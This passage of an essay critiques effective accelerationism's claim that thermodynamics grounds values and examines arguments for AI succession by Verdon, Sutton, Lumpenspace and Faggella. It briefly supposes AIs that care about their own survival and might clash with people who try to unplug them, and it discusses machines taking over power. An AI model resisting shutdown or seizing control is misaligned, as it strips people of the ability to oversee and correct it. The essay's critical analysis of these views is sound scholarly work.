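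He is right that strict controls can prevent good surprises as well as bad ones. But people often manage to limit the bad ones much more. Drug companies test thousands of strange molecules on cells in a dish first, so a poisonous one kills cells rather than patients. Similarly, the walkers can explore boldly because one who falls off a cliff doesn't take everyone else along.

Verdon also compares civilization to an investor. Money kept out of the market is safe but doesn't grow, while the wealth of people who take "calculated risks" compounds. But the size of the risk matters. Suppose a gambler wins 60 percent of her bets at even odds. If she stakes everything she has each time, she maximizes her expected wealth, but her chance of having any money left after ten bets is about one in 165. According to a formula the physicist John Kelly published in 1956, her money grows fastest in the long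 run if she stakes a fifth of it each time.

Verdon himself sets a limit on selection. He told Manifold that governments are slow to improve because, unlike badly run companies, they seldom die out, but he added that selective pressure at the scale of a country would be devastating for the people in it. When a company fails, its employees look for other jobs. Cultures can also lose out peacefully, when their members copy the neighbours or move away, but many have lost out through conquest, famine and disease. If that is too much suffering to accept for better government, it is hard to see why it would be acceptable as a way to find out which values are right.

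### What has to persist

Verdon says people have evolved to want the "selfish bits" of information that make them up, both genes and memes, to last into the future. He encourages people to accelerate for the sake of their family, company, clan or "whatever" they are trying to preserve, so the advice depends heavily on what that is.

If you want your genes to survive, the prospects are modest however fast civilization grows. A child carries half of your genome and a grandchild about a quarter. After ten generations, or roughly 250 years, a descendant's average share is below a thousandth. But any two people share nearly all of their DNA, so most of yours will persist as long as there are people. For someone who wants that, avoiding human extinction matters far more than whether her own region grows faster than the next.

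Many people care more about their ideas. Verdon says he is at peace with dying because he will leave behind bits of information that affect culture and technology. That attitude is attractive, but an influence can outlast what its author cared about. Furniture makers still copy the Shakers' plain, elegant chairs, and millions of people know the tune of the Shaker song "Simple Gifts". If any lasting imprint counts, the Shakers have been fairly successful, even though most people who sit in the chairs have no interest in the faith that produced them.

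Finally, suppose it is enough for anything at all to persist. The two Voyager spacecraft carry gold-plated records with greetings in 55 languages that may remain playable for a billion years. Few people would say that humanity had survived if only these records were left. The records don't grow or consume anything, so someone who wanted only to leave a trace would have no further need for acceleration.

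Verdon argues that being pro-acceleration correlates the bits that describe you with whatever will be fit in the future. That can happen because you find a fitter way to pursue what you value, or because you give it up for something fitter. A family bakery threatened by a supermarket might learn to bake more cheaply and keep selling its bread. Or it might sell its name to the supermarket, dismiss its bakers and close its ovens. The name survives in both cases, but the owner would have good reason to care whether the baking does too. Similarly, a society that tries to keep up with its competitors by giving up whatever slows it down may lose what it valued, even if it survives.

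### Values that cannot compete

The selection argument has a stronger form that doesn't depend on redefining "ought" or on wanting to live forever. Whatever you value, someone has to be around to act on it. If people who value friendship, art or kindness always lose to people who care only about growth, eventually nobody will promote those values. Anyone who is serious about her values must therefore first make sure that they can survive competition.

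Compound growth makes this pressure look hard to resist. Suppose two groups can both earn 5 percent a year, but one reinvests everything while the other spends a tenth of its earnings on music and festivals, and so grows at 4.5 percent. After 200 years the first group is about 2.6 times as large as the second, and after 1,000 years about 118 times. Nick Land draws the extreme conclusion that under open-ended selection the pursuit of intelligence and power stops being a means to other ends and becomes the only end that can last.

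The argument is right that people who want to protect something need the strength to protect it, but this makes growth a means of protecting what they value. A woman who learns that societies that value friendship tend to lose to their rivals has a reason to help her own society become stronger, but not to stop valuing friendship. If everyone stopped valuing it, friendship would disappear just as surely as if the rivals had won.

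Values can also achieve something even if they eventually die out. Henry VIII began closing the English monasteries in the 1530s, and many of their hospitals closed too, but the closures did not undo the care that monks and nuns had given patients over the previous centuries. If only what lasts forever counted, growth would achieve nothing either, because the second law will eventually bring even the largest civilization to an end.

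The example of the groups with and without festivals also shows that a group can lose a competition without dying out. After 200 years the festival group is more than 6,000 times its original size and has far more music than before, though its share of the total has fallen. Whether it can continue depends on whether the larger group leaves it in peace, which is a matter of law and power. Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), between types of being that die out and types that only come to own a smaller share of the world.

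### Competition as a problem to manage

Bostrom, a philosopher, wrote that essay to challenge the belief that evolution tends to produce better and better forms of life. In one of his scenarios, people upload their minds to computers and gradually replace parts of those minds with standard modules that do the same work more efficiently. The modules aren't conscious, but anyone who refuses them falls behind. The economy keeps growing more complex and intelligent, but eventually nobody in it can enjoy anything. In another scenario, the workers remain conscious, but play, humour and art vanish because they no longer help anyone compete.

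These are possibilities, not predictions. The *Notes* assert that minds without experience would be at a disadvantage, but nobody knows whether they would be. If Bostrom's first scenario came true, though, the surviving values would favour growth, as Verdon expects, and the result would be worthless.

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander described the same pressure in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm could earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm a dollar a month, so they all earn nothing. If every owner installs a filter for $300 a month, they each earn $700. If one owner then switches his filter off, he earns $999 and the others earn $699. The others now have a reason to switch theirs off too, and if they all do, they earn nothing again. No owner wanted a polluted lake, but an owner who keeps his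 filter on out of principle is still paying $300 a month for it, so he goes bankrupt a little sooner than the rest.

Alexander thought that four things usually keep competition from destroying everything people value: spare resources, physical limits, the need of businesses and politicians to please people, and people's ability to coordinate. He feared that new technology would weaken several of these protections.

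On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman raised AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans and could lead to our extinction. Verdon answered that AIs have to please customers, who select the ones they find useful, much as their ancestors turned wolves into dogs. This is a reasonable account of the market for AI so far. But breeders could shape dogs because they controlled the food and the mating, and customers can shape AIs only while they have the money and the power to refuse them. Docile dogs also flourished because people preferred them, so this kind of selection depends on a preference that somebody already has.

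A commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* reports that Verdon doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would have lower value. If that is really his reasoning, he is deriving an "is" from an "ought". A worse future can still happen unless something steers events towards better ones. The commenter thinks the main disagreement between e/acc and its critics is whether markets do this.

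Bostrom and Alexander doubted that they would do it reliably. Bostrom suggested changing the terms of competition, for instance by taxing or restraining those who sacrifice everything to growth, and argued that under some conditions only worldwide coordination could do this. He used the term "singleton" for a world with a single decision-maker at the top, which could be anything from a democratic world government to a dictatorship. Alexander hoped for a superintelligent AI that shared human values and was strong enough to end the destructive contests.

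This is close to the future Verdon most fears, and his fear is reasonable. He said on Manifold that concentrated power attracts people who want power for themselves. Hsu argued that partial controls wouldn't work, because if a limit on AI left out Singapore, Singapore would keep building and win. Verdon added that enforcement would have to reach "every person in a basement".

However, competitors have sometimes agreed on limits without a world government. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out nearly all of the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, although any one country could have saved money by continuing to use them. AI is more valuable than refrigerants and harder to give up, but advanced AI depends on a few suppliers. Verdon himself told Fridman that whoever captures a single point in the supply chain that runs through Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the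 Dutch machine maker ASML more or less captures the field. He meant this as a warning about monopoly, but it also suggests that a handful of governments could enforce some limits without searching people's homes.

Verdon doesn't want to leave everything to selection either. He wants to keep rival AI developers roughly equal in capability so that none can dominate the rest, and he proposes a right to own AI hardware, modelled on the Second Amendment to the US Constitution. He accepts that some regulation may have a place, though he thinks it's best to have none for now. His dispute with Bostrom is therefore partly about which rules would prevent the worst outcomes of competition, and whom we could trust to enforce them.

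## The replies that the physics is an aesthetic or a useful belief

A supporter can accept every objection so far and still keep the thermodynamics. She can call it an aesthetic that gives people a picture of something grand to belong to. Or she can defend it as a useful belief because it makes people hopeful and motivates them to build things. Neither reply tries to derive a duty from physics, so neither commits the mistakes that Hume and Moore described.

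### Thermodynamics as an aesthetic

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked Verdon whether e/acc was to some degree a cult. Verdon answered that it was fun and rebellious, and that it practised "meta-irony", which leaves outsiders unsure whether the members are serious. As an example, he said that "we talk about thermodynamics being our god". They sometimes did cult-like things, he added, but had no ceremonies or robes. ("Not yet," said Fridman.)

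At other times he sounded sincere. He described people, technology, capital and ideas as parts of "a beautiful machine" that created us, and said that part of e/acc is appreciating the principle by which the machine adapts. The thought that he was contributing to its growth inspired him.

Physics can move people without misleading them. Carl Sagan often told people they were "made of star-stuff", which is true, and many found it consoling although it didn't tell them what to do. A picture like this can express what someone already values, as a flag does, and help them through dull work. An engineer who has spent a week looking for a fault in a power supply may search more cheerfully if she thinks she is helping life reach the stars.

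People who accept the second law of thermodynamics can have very different feelings about it. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Verdon recalled how easily a physicist can become a nihilist by reasoning that the universe will run down, so nothing has any point. He escaped that mood by studying the forces that produced life and intelligence. Bertrand Russell, in an essay of 1903, expected the death of the solar system to bury everything people had achieved, and urged his readers to cherish their ideals in defiance of an indifferent universe.

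An aesthetic also gives no reason to someone who doesn't share it. Suppose a translator who has lost most of her work to AI hears that the machine is beautiful. If she isn't moved, she hasn't made a mistake. Verdon could ask her to look again, as a critic might with a painting, and point out that the same system developed her asthma medicine. That might persuade her, but it appeals to the benefit of the medicine rather than the beauty of the machine.

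People also can't settle a dispute about risk by agreeing on what is beautiful. In 1909 the Italian poet Filippo Marinetti, who founded Futurism, declared a roaring motor car more beautiful than the Winged Victory of Samothrace. Someone can share his taste and still want the car to have brakes. The same manifesto glorified war, so a love of speed doesn't guarantee good judgment. Verdon told Fridman that because we cherish life and consciousness, we have a responsibility to "scale" them in order to preserve them. But people are often careful with what they cherish. The owner of a Stradivarius might play it every night, lend it to a student or lock it in a vault. Admiring the violin isn't enough to decide between these, because she also needs to know about risks such as humidity and theft.

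In *E/acc rising*, the writer Michelle Santiago Cortés treats e/acc as an identity label and compares the turnover of ideologies among technologists to that of fast fashion. She means this as a criticism. Going out of fashion does not make a style worse, but a style is a bad basis for decisions about AI whose effects may last for decades.

Verdon himself can't rely on the aesthetic reply, because he also makes factual claims. He told Fridman that the irony was partly camouflage that let the movement "sneak in deep truths", since it is very hard to argue with a cartoon frog. But people can be wrong about deep truths, so critics are entitled to set the irony aside and check them. In the same interview he called the laws of physics "the only prior we have" for predicting the future. That is a claim about evidence, and admiring the laws would not make it true.

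### Hyperstition

The pragmatic reply is closer to how Verdon describes his motives. In the early-2023 conversation, he said that e/acc "was designed as a memetic warfare weapon of positivity". In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), he said that friends of friends in and around effective altruism had become depressed about the future, and that some had taken their own lives. He wanted to engineer a culture of optimism that would spread like a virus. He said the post on thermodynamics began as notes for himself.

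Others have defended the movement in similar terms. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, the investor Joe Lonsdale presents it as a "cultural counterforce" to doomers and to people who want economies to stop growing. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* calls accelerationism an "overdue corrective" to years of gloom in Silicon Valley.

Verdon uses the idea of hyperstition, that some beliefs help make themselves true, to explain how a mood could have such large effects. Zoda (2021), in *Hyperstitional Communication and the Reactosphere*, takes the concept from the archives of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, an experimental group at the University of Warwick in the 1990s whose members included Nick Land. Sociologists already called much the same thing a self-fulfilling prophecy. Robert Merton's 1948 example was a bank run. If enough depositors believe that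 a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails.

In 2023 Verdon applied the idea mainly to general moods. He told Fridman that people make a worse future more likely by expecting it, and a better one more likely by expecting it and believing they can bring it about. He said the movement's goal was to get the whole system of people, technology, capital and ideas to become self-aware and "hyperstitiously engineer its own growth".

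By 2026 he was making a more specific and more doubtful claim. In the Manifold interview *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, he said that "hyperstition is very real" and that people obsessed with AI doom are making it more likely. If they stopped thinking about it, he said, the danger would be much lower. He compared this to driving, where the car goes where the driver looks. He also appealed to active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that brains both predict the world and act to make their predictions come true. The topic has its own chapter, "Hyperstition vs AI Doom", which runs for about twenty minutes near the start of the interview.

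Beliefs like those in Merton's example come true because of how people act on them. Depositors who fear a bank's collapse withdraw their money, and the withdrawals cause the collapse. But a town council that raises its embankment because it expects a flood makes the flood less likely to reach the town. Aircraft accident investigators spend their working days thinking about crashes, and their work has helped make flying much safer.

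Verdon's own examples fit this pattern. He said that people obsessed with dangerous viruses start exploring designs close to the worst ones, and then something leaks from a laboratory. That is a reasonable worry about some research, but the danger comes from making the viruses, and someone equally frightened of them might campaign to stop the experiments. He also warned that a subculture that wants to unplug machines and bomb data centres could provoke a conflict with any AI that came to care about its own survival. That could happen too, and it is a reason not to threaten such machines, but people can think about whether the machines would be safe without threatening them.

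One of his examples is the AI boom. He says the doomers described human-level AI so vividly that the heads of the labs saw a hugely valuable product and hurried to build it. One of his interviewers remarked that some people in Berkeley now regret having pushed the technology forward this way. If this is right, the pessimists helped cause the acceleration that Verdon wanted and they had hoped to prevent, though the outcome they feared has not happened so far. So a belief's cheerful or gloomy tone is a poor guide to what it will lead people to do.

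Hyperstition also fits awkwardly with Verdon's claims about inevitability. He said on Manifold that progress is inevitable and that "you don't actually have the power to stop" it, but also that the world is far more steerable than people think. He could reconcile these by saying that people can change the speed and the suffering along the way but not the direction. In that case, any reason he has for running a movement must be that speed is good or suffering is bad, since the direction would be the same without the movement.

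### Whether the belief does good

A belief can be useful without being true. William James described a climber who can escape from a ledge only by a dangerous leap. If he trusts that he can make it, he is more likely to succeed, and James thought it reasonable for him to believe. But his confidence doesn't shorten the leap, and the example works only if there is no other way off. If rescuers with a rope are an hour away, the same confidence could kill him. E/acc's optimism might similarly help an engineer finish a difficult project, but she shouldn't use it to judge whether the project is safe.

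Justifying a belief by its effects also requires evidence of those effects, and Verdon offers mainly anecdotes. He said on Manifold that he often gets messages from people who used to be depressed about AI and say e/acc saved them, some by inspiring them to start companies. According to AlphaGrowth's transcript, he had coached a couple of young founders with good results. He also credits optimism for his own company, saying that only a "slightly insane" optimist would have tried to reinvent the chip from scratch.

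There's no reason to doubt these stories, and helping someone out of despair is an achievement. But people who tried e/acc and felt no better, or who lost their savings on a start-up, are less likely to write and thank him. To find out the movement's overall effect, someone would have to compare people who adopted it with similar people who didn't.

Verdon also thinks e/acc helped to prevent the over-regulation of AI in the United States ("we won, right? At least for now"). It may have, but the industry's lobbying, rivalry with China and the result of a presidential election also helped, and it is hard to tell how much difference e/acc's memes made.

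Research on optimism in general is also mixed. In a 2002 study, the psychologists Gabriele Oettingen and Doris Mayer followed German graduates who were looking for work. Those who rated their chances highly did better than the rest, but those who often daydreamed about success sent out fewer applications, received fewer job offers and earned less two years later. It would be worth finding out whether e/acc encourages high expectations or daydreaming. Verdon's advice to go and build something sounds more like high expectations, while images of a civilization spread among the stars could easily become daydreams.

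Even complete evidence about the effects wouldn't settle which of them are good. Hyperstition works for any content, and Zoda writes about how it helps far-right memes spread. A supporter can't answer that e/acc's effects are good because they increase growth if she values growth because of the thermodynamics she has just agreed to treat as merely useful. She needs another standard, and Verdon's concern for his depressed friends suggests one, because he wanted them to stop suffering. That is an excellent reason, but it comes from outside his physics, in which he says suffering doesn't count as objective.

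The argument that e/acc is a counterweight likewise assumes a view about where the right balance lies. Verdon told Fridman that the optimum is "always somewhere in the middle" and that he was pushing from one side because too many people were pushing from the other. He said he would favour AI safety work if nobody were doing it. On Manifold he described Beff Jezos as an "instrumental character" who takes the position opposite to the prevailing one, hoping for a later synthesis.

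This is a sensible way to correct a lopsided debate. But because he chose the position for its effect on other people's opinions, the fact that he holds it is weak evidence that it is right. If opinion swung far enough towards acceleration, the same strategy would mean campaigning for caution. To judge when opinion had swung that far, people would need to know how dangerous AI is and how much good it could do.

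### A strong claim and a modest one

These replies make e/acc easier to defend, but they also make it tempting for supporters to use the strong version when recruiting and the modest one when criticized. Zvi Mowshowitz accused Verdon of using this tactic, which philosophers call a motte and bailey, in the debate with Leahy. He distinguished a reasonable Jezos, whom he would have been happy to work with, from a bolder one who got carried away with the physics, and complained that Verdon switched between them. He also described a third, the abusive Twitter persona, which was absent from the debate.

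Verdon's interviews give the charge some support. Early in his conversation with Fridman, he said that physics makes a better future statistically likely. Much later, he called e/acc a "very thin cultural framework" and said that "we just say" that adaptation based on thermodynamics produced us, and that the process is good and ought to continue. This statement takes the disputed step from a tendency to a duty, although the word "just" makes it sound like a small claim.

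People are often blunter in a tweet than in a three-hour conversation, though, and that needn't be dishonest. Verdon says openly that short, provocative posts spread better and that he prefers longer formats for nuance. A fairer test is whether someone who weakens the premise also weakens the practical conclusion. If physics showed that slowing down was wrong, people would have a reason to oppose every limit on AI. The weaker claim that many people are too gloomy gives them a reason only to be more optimistic and then judge each proposed limit on its merits. Someone who retreats to that claim but still opposes every limit needs other grounds.

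The best defence against the charge is that e/acc isn't a single doctrine. Verdon told Fridman that there's "not just one way to think about e/acc", that he shouldn't control it, and that he encourages people to start competing versions, or "forks". He counted Vitalik Buterin's d/acc among them and described it as a middle ground between e/acc and AI safety. Mowshowitz himself estimated that only about 15 percent of people who put "e/acc" in their profiles accept the most extreme view he attributes to its founder. It would be unfair to accuse the others of hiding a view they don't hold.

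This reply defends the movement as a whole, but Mowshowitz was complaining about one man in one conversation. And if supporters don't share a doctrine, nobody can cite their number as support for the thermodynamics. A vague position is also hard to test and gives readers less to examine. In the early-2023 conversation, bayeslord explained that he and Verdon had been too busy to write 50,000-word rebuttals, so they published only their principles. They hadn't planned it, but they found that being hard to pin down left critics with less to attack.

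E/acc's opponents face the same temptation. *mottes and baileys in ai discourse*, a LessWrong discussion among people worried about AI, considers using a "mild motte-and-bailey" to hold a broad coalition together. One participant argues that frightening people into a single action wouldn't be enough, because humanity will have to do some fairly complicated things, and several dozen political and business leaders must understand the problem clearly. The point also applies to optimists, because leaders who adopt e/acc for its energy will need more than a slogan to decide which AI systems to release.

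### Arguments that need no thermodynamics

Several of the movement's arguments don't depend on its physics at all, so the objections to thermodynamic value claims leave them untouched.

One argument draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 point that no central planner can collect everything people know about their own circumstances. Verdon told Fridman that if all 10,000 employees of a company reported directly to its chief executive, even an AI in that job would struggle to take everything in. Companies therefore let people close to a problem handle it day to day, while managers check less often but look at more of the work. He compared this with error correction in quantum computers, where, he said, layers of local checks work best. The comparison helps explain the argument but does not strengthen it.

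Bayeslord applied the argument to AI policy. He said that rules written for next week might work, but that it was laughable to think anyone could write rules to steer civilization for thousands of years. Verdon used the example of the pandemic, in which China committed the whole country early to one policy, while American states tried different policies and could learn from one another. The evidence is more mixed than he suggested, since more than a million Americans died of Covid, and the vaccines came from competing companies with a great deal of central funding. But it is the right kind of evidence, and economists and epidemiologists can debate it without appealing to thermodynamics.

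Another argument is that technology has done people enormous good. A participant in the same conversation said that most of those taking part were alive because of it. For most of history roughly half of all children died before adulthood, and now fewer than one in twenty dies before the age of five. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that if a new drug would save 100,000 people a year, delaying it for a year without good reason means 100,000 people die. He also argued that stagnation since the 1970s has turned politics into a fight over how to divide a fixed amount of wealth. The bridge premise in the drug example is that it is bad when people die, which hardly anyone disputes. The argument doesn't apply equally to every technology, because a delay that prevents a disaster can also save lives.

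The danger of concentrated power may be the most persuasive of the three. Verdon called it one of the biggest existential risks and feared a future in which only a few companies and the government control AI. He pointed to the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when a handful of board members came close to bringing down the company. He and bayeslord also feared a global "panopticon", a system of total surveillance. Bayeslord had in mind a 2019 paper in which Nick Bostrom examined such surveillance as a way to survive if some future technology made mass destruction easy. Bostrom had more reservations about it than bayeslord's paraphrase suggests.

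Verdon added that the demand for safety has no end, because someone who is 99.9999 percent safe can always ask for another nine. The same is true of aircraft, and regulators have to decide when a further gain in safety is no longer worth the trade-offs. But with AI, those trade-offs might include a loss of freedom, and he is right to insist on counting it.

This argument doesn't always favour speed. Fridman observed that slowing down and speeding up can each centralise power or spread it. If one lab pulled far enough ahead, rapid progress could produce the concentration of power that Verdon fears, which he proposed to prevent by keeping open-source models close behind the leaders. Whether that would work, and whether it would also give dangerous capabilities to people who would misuse them, depends on how wide the gap is and what the models can do.

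## What the objections mean for AI succession

Verdon wants AI spread so widely that no company or government can dominate everyone else. That doesn't settle who will be in charge once machines can do nearly everything better than people. AI succession means AI replacing humans as the main holders of power and makers of the future. It needn't involve anyone's death, since a group can lose power and survive, as the Habsburg family did after losing its empire in 1918.

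### Four claims

People who discuss succession tend to run four claims together:

- Succession will happen.
- Nobody can stop it.
- It would be good.
- People should hasten it.

A person can hold one of these views without the others. Many AI safety researchers think succession may well happen and would be terrible. A farmer who is glad that her daughter will one day run the farm may not want to hand it over this spring. Because of the is-ought gap, the forecast that machines will take over doesn't establish that this would be good, and neither would proof that nobody can stop it. Such proof would only make it pointless to advise people to hurry, just as Mill thought it was pointless to tell people to obey the laws of nature.

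The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which disclaim any special allegiance to biology, do more than forecast that higher intelligence will win out. Jezos and bayeslord describe some in the movement, including Verdon, as "post-humanists" rather than transhumanists, who hope to improve human beings with technology. They also call direct work on moving intelligence out of living bodies one of the best ways to speed up the growth of civilization. They don't claim that nobody can prevent this move, since their physics implies only a bias.

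By July 2026, when he spoke to Manifold, Verdon was more definite that these changes were inevitable and gentler about the outcome. He hoped for a symbiosis in which neither humans nor AIs would be parasites on the other. He was interested in aligning machines with human wishes and human culture with the persistence of machines. He expected people who keep their present biology unchanged to become less and less fit and die out. Others would redesign their genes with AI's help or merge with machines, and some machines would have no tie to humans. He thought all of this would happen whatever anyone did, and said he was at peace with that.

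Symbiosis, a more appealing prospect than replacement, requires each side to have something the other needs. Verdon relies on markets to align the interests of people and machines, as they already do for people and companies. Markets do this well while both parties have something to trade. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and about three million by 1960, because tractors and lorries had taken over their work. People kept some of the rest out of affection. If machines come to do all our work more cheaply, our place in the partnership will depend on our owning property that they respect, or on their caring about us, and markets guarantee neither.

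### Whether anyone can stop it

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, has a better argument for inevitability than the one in the *Notes*. He won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program finds out by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave the argument in four steps:

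1. No government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession to AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable. His argument does not rely on thermodynamics, so objections to e/acc's physics do not affect it.

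Sutton called the four steps "clear and sure to happen", which seems too strong. The world has no consensus today, but people could still reach one about a particular technology before anyone builds superintelligent machines, and then his conclusion wouldn't follow. Intelligence also leads to power less reliably than he implies. Brilliant physicists built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project, but Truman, who was not a physicist, decided what to do with it. A superintelligent machine might be much further ahead of us than Oppenheimer was of Truman. The gap might then be more like the one between humans and chimpanzees, which would support Sutton. But this is only a reason to think succession is likely if people build such machines and give them room to act, and it doesn't show that people must do either.

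Sutton's conclusion is also very broad. It would be true if people with brain implants governed the world in the year 3000, an outcome many opponents of succession could accept. Patel accepted all four steps and still wanted to know which kind of succession we would get. Sutton agreed that succession could turn out well or badly, so in this conversation he did not treat its inevitability as proof that it would be good.

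### The universe's point of view

Elsewhere, Sutton has come closer to doing so. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he told an audience in Singapore that the outcome of AI would be an "unalloyed good". In *The future of AI*, a February talk in Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) described AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, "in which case" we should embrace it with courage and pride. He thus infers an "ought" directly from an "is". Our own deaths are also inevitable, and we may need courage to face them, but few people would consider them a reason for pride.

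He gave Patel a fuller reason. If we take "the point of view of the universe" rather than a human one, he said, we can see four great stages: dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed minds. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, produce intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works. Designers who understand intelligence will be able to change minds in new ways and much faster.

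That difference is real, and it's understandable that Sutton, who has spent his life on the problem, finds it thrilling. But a stage isn't better because it comes later. Astronomers expect a still later stage, in which the last stars have burned out, and coming later won't make that one better either. Sutton's phrase "the point of view of the universe" has an older use in moral philosophy. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that, from this point of view, the good of one individual matters no more than the equal good of another. Applying Sidgwick's impartial view to the designed minds requires first finding out whether anything is good for them, a step that Sutton's argument seems to leave out.

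Sutton also has reasons that don't depend on cosmic history. He told Patel that he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. He also said that humans should avoid feeling entitled to run things because they were here first. Patel answered that a Russian in the 1900s might also have thought things were going badly, but would have been wise to ask what kind of change was being proposed before supporting it. Sutton then said it was very important that change be voluntary rather than imposed.

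This is a moral premise, and a good one, but it fits badly with the claim that succession is inevitable. Although a person can refuse to use an AI assistant, she can't refuse to live in a world that AIs run if nobody has the power to prevent it. Sutton could mean that people should be free to choose their own part in the new world. That freedom is worth having, but it doesn't include a say in whether that world comes about.

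His latest remarks are milder. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast about the company he had founded with a former student, a host asked what would happen if everything went right and suggested that humans would become irrelevant. Sutton replied, "I don't think that's true at all," and said he expected the world to become more exciting for them. He may not have changed his mind about succession, since people can matter in a world they don't govern. But he defended the future by what it would be like for humans to live in it, which is an ordinary standard that anyone can apply.

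### Intelligence without thermodynamics

Some accelerationists who welcome succession care little about e/acc's physics. In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, a 2026 episode of his podcast Doom Debates, Liron Shapira asked the blogger Lumpenspace whether he was on Verdon's side. Lumpenspace replied that he didn't care much about thermodynamics but cared a lot about intelligence and evolution. He thought there was perhaps a 30 percent chance that no biological humans would be left within a generation or two, and almost no chance that the universe would lose everything of value. He valued some things about humanity, but very few that we share with monkeys.

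Lumpenspace's optimism depends on rejecting the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The standard illustration is a superintelligent machine that wants only to fill the universe with paperclips. Lumpenspace thinks no such machine will exist, because turning everything into paperclips is boring. He argued that goals become more varied and easier to change as intelligence increases, from a thermostat to an ant, a mouse, a cat and a person. Somewhere around crows or primates, he thinks, animals begin to examine their own goals and revise them. He couldn't imagine the mathematician John von Neumann setting out to be the best in the world at sudoku.

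Shapira asked Lumpenspace to imagine a program that can plan its way to whatever goal someone gives it, and asked why it would get bored after 20 years if nobody had programmed boredom into it. Lumpenspace answered that a system that can only carry out a fixed goal isn't particularly intelligent, because intelligence is for choosing goals. This may be a reasonable way to use the word, but a machine that could outplan every general on Earth and had the fixed goal of making paperclips would be just as dangerous to people whether or not he called it intelligent.

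The evidence from animals is real, but it all comes from creatures shaped by evolution. Boredom helps animals find new food and children learn, but a machine with a different history might lack it. Revising a goal also requires a standard to judge it by. For example, a man who gives up sudoku because it wastes his talents already wants to use his talents well. People's ability to reflect on their aims therefore doesn't tell us what aims a mind with very different starting points would end up with.

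Superintelligent goals could be terrible even if Lumpenspace is right that they will be complex. He didn't claim otherwise. When Shapira suggested that the machines' future might look bad to us, Lumpenspace agreed that it might even look horrible, and said this would be fine because the machines would value things we are unable to understand. That is a demanding bridge premise. We do defer to people who understand more than we do, as when a patient accepts a treatment she can't follow. But she has reason to think the doctor is trying to make her better, and she can usually tell afterwards whether the treatment worked. If the machines did something that looked to us like mass murder, our only reason to think it was good would be that a very intelligent being had chosen it.

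### What our ancestors would have said

Lumpenspace supported his premise with an argument about *Australopithecus*, an ape-like relative of ours that lived in Africa more than two million years ago. He argued that a modern city would have terrified it, that we are glad it could not make its descendants share its values, and that by analogy we shouldn't impose ours on what comes next. The *Notes* similarly argue that if every species in our family tree had feared "evolutionary forks from itself", our civilization would never have emerged.

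Shapira objected that an animal like that couldn't think about the distant future, and suggested imagining that we asked people from 5,000 years ago instead. He thought they would dislike some of what they saw, but guessed that at least a fifth of all humans who have ever lived would approve on the whole. Lumpenspace thought most of them would be horrified. Nobody can run the survey, and it may not matter much who is right.

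We are glad that humans succeeded *Australopithecus* because we like being here. If a crueller ape had taken over instead and learned to reflect on its past, it would be glad too. Any successor that values its own existence will approve of the events that led to it, so we can't use that approval to judge which successions were good. We think ours was an improvement because we can point to things like medicine, music and the abolition of slavery. People can ask for the same sort of evidence about machines.

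The analogy also gives us less reason to stand aside than it seems to because, unlike *Australopithecus*, people who build AI have some choice about their descendants. A mother who can protect her child from an illness doesn't hold back just because her distant ancestors couldn't.

### A worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and publishing firm, uses the term "worthy successor" for a mind so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He held a symposium on the idea in 2025. He emphasises that a worthy successor must be conscious and must keep developing new powers and new kinds of value. He calls this continual development autopoiesis, a term biologists use for the way a living thing continually produces itself.

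Faggella thinks succession could be good, but he has called the current race to build AI reckless and has argued for international coordination, because a machine that took over tomorrow might be unworthy. Shapira, who fears human extinction, told Lumpenspace that he too was open in principle to a worthy successor, but he worried that people who accept the idea soon end up endorsing whatever wins.

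Faggella's claim about expanding powers resembles e/acc and is open to some of the same doubts, since a mind can acquire new powers and use them badly. His claim about consciousness doesn't depend on physics. To judge it, we would need to know which machines are conscious and whether consciousness is enough.

### The bet against zombies

The *Notes* predict that unconscious "zombie" intelligences will lose out to conscious ones, so they treat the risk of zombie successors as one that will resolve itself. If that prediction is wrong, the growth they recommend could leave a galaxy with no conscious beings, where nothing is good or bad for anyone.

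In philosophy, a "zombie" is usually an exact physical copy of a person that has no inner life. Such a copy would behave the same way, give off the same heat and raise the same number of children, so neither thermodynamics nor natural selection could put it at a disadvantage. Jezos and bayeslord must therefore mean machines that work differently from conscious ones. But they also suggest that consciousness appears automatically once intelligence passes a certain scale. If so, there would be no highly intelligent zombies for conscious minds to defeat.

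The equations that proponents of thermodynamic value claims cite don't help decide whether an AI successor's consciousness matters. To find the probability of an outcome, a physicist would put the same numbers into Crooks's relation or England's equation whether or not the machine felt anything. Consciousness could change those numbers only by changing what the machine does or how much energy it needs to do it, and whether consciousness has either effect is a question for people who study minds.

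After damage to the part of the brain that first receives signals from the eyes, some patients say they see nothing in part of their field of vision. If a researcher asks them to guess, they can point to a light there much more often than chance would allow, but they seldom use the information unprompted. This condition, called blindsight, is some evidence suggesting that in people conscious sight does something that unconscious processing doesn't do as well.

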